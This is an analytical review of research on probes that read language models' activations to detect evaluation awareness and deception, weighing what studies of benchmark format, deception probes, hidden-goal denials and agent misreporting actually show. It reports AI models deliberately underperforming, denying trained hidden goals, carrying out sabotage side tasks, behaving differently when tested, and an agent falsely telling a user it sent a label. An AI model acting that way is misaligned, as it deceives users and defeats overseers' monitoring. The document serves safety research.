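Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two properties separately. Context means what a prompt is for, either testing a model or helping a user. Format means how it looks, either a rigid template such as a multiple-choice question or free-form text. Crossing them gives four groups:

- Benchmark questions come from three standard tests, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
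- Ordinary requests are the first messages of real chatbot conversations from a collection called ShareGPT.
- Rewritten requests are ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Conversational test items are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversation.

Devbunova trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and ordinary requests, 1,076 of each, with matched lengths. This is the usual setup, in which every test prompt has benchmark format and every user's prompt doesn't. The paired probe trained on all four groups. At layer 24, they classified these shares as "evaluation":

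| Group | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | Use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

If the four groups are equally common, the standard probe fires on 49% of test prompts and 47% of users' prompts, so it barely distinguishes the two. It does detect benchmark format, firing on 97% of prompts in that format and none of the others. The results were similar at every layer from 8 to 31.

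When Devbunova had requests rewritten in formal academic prose without a template, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations, so a formal tone alone doesn't lead to that classification. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites included answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added by mistake. Removing these raised the share of rewrites classified as evaluations from 55–70% to about 94%.

### Does paired training repair the probe?

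Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The table seems to support this, but she tested the probe on held-out items from the same four groups, so it may instead have learned to recognise where the items came from. The paper doesn't examine this possibility. Both groups of users' prompts are ShareGPT requests, and rewriting preserves their subject matter. Neither group of test prompts contains ShareGPT requests. A probe that responded only to whether a prompt resembles what people ask chatbots for could therefore classify all four groups correctly without representing tests. Length could also help, because the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's two groups.

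Testing the probes on prompts from new sources would expose a shortcut of this kind. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither classified any of them as an evaluation. We'd expect this from a probe that detects chatbot requests, since most of these prompts ask an assistant to do something. The result is weaker evidence that the probes can't recognise tests, because a real user could have sent many of the prompts word for word, so those prompts may contain nothing that indicates a test.

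The same problem affects the conversational test items. Devbunova calls the opening line of a MuTual dialogue an approximation of the original task. If that line were "Good morning, I'd like to book a table for two," nothing would mark it as part of a test without the rest of the dialogue and the candidate replies. The standard probe's 0% may then be right, and the paired probe's 100% looks suspicious because the line contains no evidence of a test.

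Restoring the rest of the item would bring back the candidate replies and the benchmark format. In many tests, the format is most of the evidence that the prompt is a test, so a model that relies on it may still be detecting tests. The experiment shows that the standard probe's output tracks the format when format and context disagree, but not whether the model treats the format as a sign of something else, such as a test.

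It is also unclear in which of the four groups the model is not being tested. Devbunova sent all of these prompts to Llama as part of an experiment, so if "being tested" means that someone is testing the model right now, it applies to every prompt. No user ever sent the rewritten requests in that form. The 94.5% count as false positives only if context means where the underlying request came from. A student who pastes in an exam paper for help is a clearer case, because no one is testing the model in any sense.

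### Models sort prompts by format too

A probe that detects format could still accurately track how the model itself classifies prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 open models and asked them to classify each one. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It correctly classified more than 90% of Devbunova's benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten requests.

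So when Devbunova's standard probe fires on a rewritten request, it agrees with Llama's answer when researchers ask whether the request is a test. The probe may have correctly detected that Llama misclassified a user's request as a test. Or Llama may have no representation of a test beyond "looks like a benchmark", and its answer may reflect only that resemblance.

Nayan and colleagues believe there is also a representation that doesn't depend on format. Paraphrasing questions from another dataset reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the probe could have relied on the subject matter, which paraphrasing leaves unchanged. Across their models, how well a probe could decode the distinction did not correlate significantly with how well the model made it when asked (ρ = −0.11).

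Larger models may use better evidence. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (September 2026), Singh and Chaudhary asked six models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. A judge model sorted the explanations. Models below 5 billion parameters cited the layout or artificial-looking details, such as mock websites, in over 90% of their explanations. The largest models did so in about 60%, and in about 35% they recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose.

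These are the reasons the models gave, and Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that they may not reflect the underlying computation. They also measured how much each token contributed to the classification in two models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale markers and more on the whole prompt, but it could also be using more surface cues. Part of their data compares GSM8K questions with real conversations, so format and context again vary together.

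The UK AI Security Institute came closer to separating the two by matching the tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, collected the institute's own sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code. They summarised the task in each session and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. Models were then shown a real transcript next to a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

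The models more easily picked out transcripts in which they had an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the task itself revealed the test. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Souly and colleagues used no probes, but their matched transcripts would be a good test for one, because a probe that distinguished real sessions from simulated ones on the same tasks couldn't be relying on the kind of task.

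### A model that marks when it takes itself to be tested

A prompt's source doesn't show whether a model believes it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and that real users sometimes test models by trying to get around their safeguards. They therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to label prompts itself, by fine-tuning it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

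When its system prompt said it belonged to this family, the model produced the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts. Both are benchmarks, so by default the model was responding to exam-like questions rather than to evaluation in general. The second stage of training probably encouraged this, because it kept only benchmark prompts with the symbol and real conversations without it.

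The symbol also responds to direct statements about whether the interaction is an evaluation, so it doesn't simply follow format. When the system prompt also said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate on MMLU fell from 99.7% to 0.1%, although the questions hadn't changed. When it said that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. This is the best evidence so far that a model can have a state that combines different signs of a test and that direct information about whether there is one overrides, but researchers trained this model to have such a state.

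Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the activations before it, using ten probes fitted to the original Qwen model. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, including one built from the pairs that Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4.7. This shows that a direction built from plausibly labeled pairs can fail to track what a model takes itself to be doing, but not that Anthropic's method fails on Claude. Fine-tuning may also have moved the relevant directions in Qwen.

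### Steering without detection

Two of the four directions came from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to write Python type hints (notes in code stating what kind of data a variable holds) when evaluated but not in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering that model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. This was a useful test of steering because the experimenters knew what the model would do if it classified its situation as deployment.

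Donnelly and colleagues used one of Hua's two directions, built from 16 pairs of prompts, both to read their own model and to steer it:

| Prompts | AUROC for predicting § | § without steering | § steered towards evaluation | § steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
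| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

On three of the four sets, the direction predicted the symbol no better than chance, but steering with it changed how often the symbol appeared. The exception was BBH, where the direction predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.931. This can be explained by the first word of the prompts, which is always "Answer" or "Make" and alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A researcher who had only the BBH score and the steering results might have concluded that the direction both detects and controls evaluation awareness.

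Steering also changes how models without this special training behave, though not always in the direction people worry about. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that steering test awareness affects whether reasoning models comply with harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, which random directions didn't do. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply more often. If the direction represented "I am being tested", and models behaved better when tested, the model should have complied less often.

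In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instructions to underperform reduced Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was deployed recovered 83%. Steering with the best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so part of the improvement from steering with features may have come from disturbing the model rather than from changing how it interpreted the situation.

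Models can also behave differently in evaluations when their reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints more often in evaluations, then resampled the models' reasoning until a detector found no mention of being evaluated. The gap in type-hint use was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. The models were distinguishing evaluations by something other than their written reasoning, which is a good reason to keep looking for that distinction in their activations.

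### What system cards report

AI companies now include internal readings of this kind in their system cards. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The first finding shows only that the difference can be decoded from the representations. Devbunova's standard probe would also distinguish evaluations from real usage if the evaluations had a recognisable format.

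Anthropic (2026) also examined evaluation awareness for the Claude Opus 4.6 card, and tested the effect of inhibiting the model's representations of it. According to the result thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern in that model, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

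Anthropic offers two interpretations for Opus 4.6. The model may behave worse in realistic conditions than in tests, because it won't suspect that it is being tested. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. If the second interpretation is right, "something is off about this request" might describe the representation more accurately than "being tested". Controlling for benchmark format, another alternative explanation, wouldn't rule this out.

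thezvi suggests that this should be easy to check. One way would be to collect harmful requests from real use, where no one is testing the model. If the representations are active there too, and inhibiting them makes the model equally cooperative, they help it to recognise misuse in general. If they are mostly inactive there, the model is relying on them to refuse in tests, and the reassuring test results are less likely to hold up in deployment.

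### False alarm or correct reading of format?

More exam papers from students won't reveal whether a state that responds to them is a test detector that failed or a format detector that succeeded, because of the disjunction problem. These experiments could:

| Experiment | If the state is for benchmark format | If the state is for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model truthfully that no one is testing it, and leave the exam paper as it is. | It stays active. | It becomes weaker. |
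| Give the model a test that looks like ordinary work but contains a clue, such as a forgotten grading script. | It stays inactive. | It becomes active when the model reaches the clue. |
| Suppress the state on the exam paper. | The model stops answering in exam style. | The model stops doing what it otherwise does only in tests, but keeps to the requested format. |
| Find out which firings training rewarded. | Those on exam-like text of every kind. | Those on real tests, with the others merely tolerated. |

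Donnelly and colleagues performed the first experiment on their model's symbol, and the result favoured the view that it represents tests. For the standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evidence suggests that it detects benchmark format instead. The probe hasn't responded to any test that lacks this format, so no one has shown that it can recognise tests, as it would have to for its firings on rewritten requests to count as failed recognition. Those firings are best described as correct detections of benchmark format that have been mislabelled as detections of tests. Its hits on real benchmark questions (98.8%) are then correct about tests only by luck, since the probe would have fired on the same questions if a student had sent them.

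That result covers one probe on a small model, and a larger model that reasons about why someone would send a prompt could be different. Such a model might still see a student's exam paper and wrongly conclude that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks occur in tests and in deployment, whatever makes a model suspect a test will be present in both. A model that often mistakes real requests for tests will treat those users as it treats its examiners, so its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to how it treats them. A model that rarely makes this mistake is more worrying, because it could treat users differently from examiners.

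## Do deception probes detect deception?

Researchers can check whether an evaluation-awareness probe was right by finding out who sent the prompt and why. Deception is harder to check. To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something false, so whether a model is deceiving depends on what it takes to be true and what its answer is for, and a transcript may show neither. Researchers who train deception probes therefore label their examples by something easier to check, usually whether a statement is false or whether the prompt told the model to lie. But a false statement may be an honest mistake, and a model told to lie may give the right answer anyway. People can also deceive with true statements. For example, a child who ate the cake might say that the dog was in the kitchen, to suggest that the dog ate it.

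### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early probes in this area were meant to detect whether a statement is true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. A working truth probe could help catch lies, because a monitor could compare the probe's output with what the model says. But B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that the classifiers misclassified negated versions of their own training statements, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

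Lennart Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* summarises. A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns a mixture of two directions, one for truth and one whose meaning flips under negation. In simplified form,

score = a·t + b·t·p

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. On plain statements the score is (a + b)·t, so training can't tell a from b. On negated statements it is (a − b)·t, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7:

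| Statement | t | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The second term depends on whether the statement would be true without "not", which for these sentences means whether the city is in the country named. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions.

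The same kind of ambiguity arises when the truth matches the answer that a prompt prescribes, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival, so the true and prescribed answers differ only with the rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play this game lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of listener scored 1.000 on the same activations.

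The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Steering along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model's lie depends on that direction. But the probe's result does show that the model still represented the truth, so a lost representation can't explain the 0.006.

Training a new probe for each condition can also make a model appear to change. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 14 different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, trained under a separate reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For one wording, both probes classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe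 scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986. The activations were identical, so this gap comes entirely from the probes.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer than retraining it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Directions frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### Instructed pairs and role-play

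A truth probe doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed at the intention to lie instead. Natarajan and colleagues describe their main recipe, which works like this:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's response to two prompts. One says "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".
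3. Discard the last five tokens, so that the text stops before it becomes clear whether the statement is true.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations at the remaining response tokens to predict which prompt the model received.

To score a new response, researchers average the probe's outputs over the response's tokens. The two examples in each training pair contain the same words after the prompt, so the probe can't rely on the response's topic, length or wording. But the "deceptive" examples contain no completed falsehood and deceive no one. Only the instruction to play a deceptive person reliably distinguishes them from the other examples.

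A second probe used role-play examples, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In one, scouts will be at the next game, so an athlete with a swollen ankle assures the coach that it is fine. These examples do contain false statements and a motive for making them, but both belong to the character.

The instructed-pairs probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Facts about whales have little in common with insider trading, so this is good evidence that the probe learned something general. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that it might have learned to detect the topic of deception. A story about insider trading involves secrets even if the model doesn't lie about them.

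### Honest responses that look like lies

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with responses that resemble lies but mislead nobody. Every response counts as honest, so every firing is a false positive. The middle columns of this table classify the example that Gupta and colleagues give for each condition:

| Condition and example | Is there a false statement? | Does the text represent deceit? | Is anyone deceived? | False positive rate |
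|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: the Mona Lisa is an "utterly-unknown masterpiece, yeah right" | Yes, taken literally | No | No | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only": the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | Yes | No | No | 87–100% |
| Recital: an actor playing a student reads out a made-up excuse | Yes, within the scene | Yes | Only in the scene, if the teacher believes it | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant: the human eye can see evil spirits | Yes | No, the peasant believes it | No | 4% (instructed pairs), 96% (role-play) |
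| Visiting alien: the largest country is Russia | No | No | No | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase: the athlete's assurance to the coach, reworded | Yes, within the story | Yes | Only in the story | Below 36% |
| Translation: a healthy employee's claim to be ill, in Spanish | Yes, within the story | Yes | Only in the story | Below 36% |

A condition in which the model gave counterfactual answers also fell in the 87–100% range. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intent to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, false information, or text related to deception.

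No single item on that list fits all the results. The translation and paraphrase prompts describe a lie and its motive at length, but the probes mostly don't fire, so mentioning deceit isn't enough to activate them. The alien is also a role, and the probes rarely fire on it either. Its example is a true statement, though, so it is a poor test of whether falsehood matters.

The peasant, who sincerely believes in evil spirits, is a more informative case because the two probes disagree. The instructed-pairs probe fires on sarcasm, games and recitals, where the speaker knows the words are untrue, but hardly ever on the peasant. A probe for knowing falsehood would behave this way, but a probe for instructions to say something untrue would behave in much the same way, since the peasant's prompt asks for what the character believes. The role-play probe fires on the peasant as well, which suggests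 that it fires when a character says something false, even if the character believes it.

The low rates for translation and paraphrase may partly come from averaging scores across tokens. In both examples the model adds an honest comment in its own voice about how well it preserved the meaning, and those tokens lower the average. The tests also contain no real lies for comparison. If real lies scored well above sarcasm, a higher threshold would remove many false positives.

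The probes' training data suggests that they are misnamed rather than misfiring on the recital. The instructed-pairs prompt tells the model to "pretend", which is also what an actor does when delivering a liar's line. For the recital, Gupta and colleagues took lines that the role-play data had already labelled deceptive and put them in a harmless setting. A probe that has learned to detect "someone in this role is lying" is right about the student in the scene. Its output is wrong only if it is supposed to show that the model is deceiving the person it is talking to.

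Instructed-pairs probes also often flag fiction and role-play, according to a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues that Natarajan and colleagues cite. Levy found in 2024 that related classifiers caught most deception but also flagged a lot of harmless text. The classifiers were better at separating the recall of facts from tasks such as writing science fiction than at separating honesty from deception.

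### Lie, or instruction to lie?

Models don't always obey an instruction to lie, so researchers can test whether a probe detects the instruction or the falsehood. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on the Gemma 3 models' answers to factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer. The probe for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. The probe was therefore detecting the deceptive prompt, or something the prompt causes, whether or not the model said anything false.

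*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* notes that this is also compatible with the probe detecting an intent to deceive. A model could try to lie and accidentally say something true, but this should be rare for simple factual questions. If the model ignored the instruction, a probe for intent should not have fired.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that instructed pairs capture intent rather than content. But a probe that detects only the instruction would also depend heavily on its wording.

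With the default prompts, the probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. It scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into contradicting what they know, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Explicit instructions to lie don't fully explain the default probe's results, since it also scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

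Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception and that each needs its own probe. They wrote 23 pairs of prompts, most of them for types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best of these probes for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached 0.721. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the specialised probes using the test results, so the comparison overstates their advantage.

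Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So honest and deceptive responses are almost always separable within a dataset, but the direction that separates them in one dataset often fails in another. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found the same with its largest model, where a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on MASK and one trained on MASK scored 0.502 on role-play. The model may represent different kinds of deception differently, or each probe may have learned a quirk of its dataset, as the standard evaluation-awareness probe learned benchmark format.

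### Style, and what varied training repairs

A deceptive system prompt can change how a model writes as well as what it says. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes by asking models to give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, such as pirate, robotic and sarcastic. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.993 on ordinary answers to 0.485 on the styled ones, no better than chance.

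The paper then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where it averaged 0.983. The paper concludes that the original collapse came from narrow training data, but it measured the collapse and the recovery at different layers of the model. At the layer used for the second experiment, a probe trained without any added styles already averaged about 0.92 across all eight. Moving to another layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery. Varied training made a smaller difference, raising the average on the four unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983. The score for sarcasm improved most, from 0.793 to 0.932, but was still the lowest.

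Robustness to style also doesn't show whether the probe detects deception or the instruction to deceive. That instruction is still in the prompt when the model talks like a pirate, so a probe that got better at detecting the instruction would show the same improvement.

One competing explanation that failed is that the probe picks up uncertainty, since models may be less certain about their next word when they lie. Removing the part of the probe's score that could be predicted from uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

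### Falsehoods that a transcript can't reveal

Suppose two models both say that they have no hidden goal, and only one is telling the truth. Nothing in the text shows which, so a probe that tells them apart can't be relying on wording, topic or style. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues ran this test in *Telling FIBS* (2026). Their probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

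Hollinsworth and colleagues target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes a fact: a clear statement of it in the context, a consistent answer when nothing pressures the model, or training that required the model to learn it.

They trained their probes mainly on the first kind, using up to 152,980 transcripts from a collection called FIBS. Most of these consist of an existing honest or deceptive answer, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" reply. This gives four combinations, including honest confessions of a lie and false denials of one. A conversation about deceit can therefore end in an honest or a dishonest reply, which makes the topic much less useful for telling the two apart.

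At test time, researchers often subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which cancels out anything the context adds equally to both. Suppose a story about insider trading adds 2 to every score, and on top of that a false reply scores 0.9 and a true one 0.1. If the model has lied and the question is whether it was truthful, "Yes" scores 2.9 and "No" scores 2.1, so the difference is 0.8. If it was honest, the difference is −0.8.

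The hidden-goal tests used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a goal and deny it. The probes had to separate denials of the model's own goal from denials of goals it didn't have. They scored between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that another monitor could detect from the model's written reasoning, and hid that reasoning from the probe. The scores therefore apply to lies detectable from the written reasoning, and might be lower for other lies.

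Each model had practised denying its own goal, but one of the eight provides some evidence that the probe does not simply respond to a goal's familiarity. This model promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials with enterprise customers and 2% of its denials of the same goal with free users, although the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, "believes" it has no such goal. A simpler explanation is that the denial is accurate about how the model will behave in that conversation.

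They explain the score of 0.63 in a similar way. This model deliberately fails at maths, and they argue that it may not believe it has the goal. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is reasonable, and they support it with a second method of reading activations. This independent evidence matters because if a low probe score counted as evidence that the model lacks the belief, no failure could count against the probe.

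The models' own answers carry much of the same information as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe did no better than this comparison, but the result supports the claim that the models represent the falsehood. Whatever distinguishes a true denial from a false one also shifts the model's output, even if not always enough to produce a confession.

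Two other tests support the same conclusion. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and all the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. In the other test, a model that had given the same answer to a question ten times out of ten switched after seeing a hint. The best probes almost always detected whether a model of reasonable size had switched. The political test is weaker evidence than the identical denials because its true and false answers are worded differently.

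The same training also helped detect sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave coding agents a hidden side task and used the probe to detect, after each step, whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. The probe's AUROC was 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. All the positive examples contained an instruction to sabotage, but the negative examples included steps that the same agents took before they started the side task, so detecting the instruction alone would not have been enough.

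### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* studies lies that no one explicitly asked for. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label by email but couldn't open the attachment. It created a text file with the original file name and told the user it had sent the printable label. An automated auditor compares such reports with the record of the agent's actions and labels a report as falsification if the record contradicts any of its claims. This criterion explicitly excludes intent.

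Despite its AUROC of 0.979, the falsification probe flagged only 21 of 37 such transcripts (56.8%) at a false positive rate of 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. With so few transcripts, a few cases could change either figure considerably.

False alarms are also more frequent than the reported rate suggests, because *AgentDecept* counts hits per transcript but false positives per turn, and its transcripts average 16 turns. If turns were independent, a false-positive rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of neutral transcripts of that length (1 − 0.98¹⁶). At 1% per turn, the figure would be about 15%. False alarms probably cluster in the same transcripts, which would lower both figures, but an operator who reviews every flagged transcript would still have to review far more than 2% of the neutral ones.

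The probe reads GLM-4.7-Flash's activations, not those of the Gemini agents, so it can't detect an agent's intent directly. It may detect when GLM-4.7-Flash internally represents a contradiction between a report and the tool results above it, which would be useful in a monitor.

### A falsehood, an instruction or an intent?

These three possible targets give the same answer when a model obeys an order to lie. They come apart in other cases:

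| Case | Knowing falsehood | Instruction to deceive | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model to lie, but it chooses to tell the truth. | No | Yes | No |
| The model gives a false answer in a game of "wrong answers only". | Yes, taken literally | No | No |
| Without instructions to lie, the model says that a failed test passed. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without instructions to lie, the model reports only the tests that passed, to hide a failure. | No | No | Yes |

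The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* fire in the first case, which suggests that they detect an instruction to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill's probes fire in the second case, where no one has asked for deception. Their firing is evidence, at most, that the model is saying something untrue or playing a character who does.

The evidence for detecting knowing falsehoods is strongest for the FIBS probes, because they can separate identical sentences by what the model has learned about itself. Gupta's honest inputs would be a good further test of whether these probes stay inactive when an actor who has recited a lie truthfully says that it was only a line.

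None of these results establishes that a probe detects intent. The last case in the table would be the most direct test, because the model misleads without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading but true statements from their target. *AgentDecept* includes them as concealment and equivocation, but adding these two categories to falsification raised the number of positive transcripts from just 37 to 39. A low score from a deception probe is therefore very weak evidence that an agent has told its user everything that matters.
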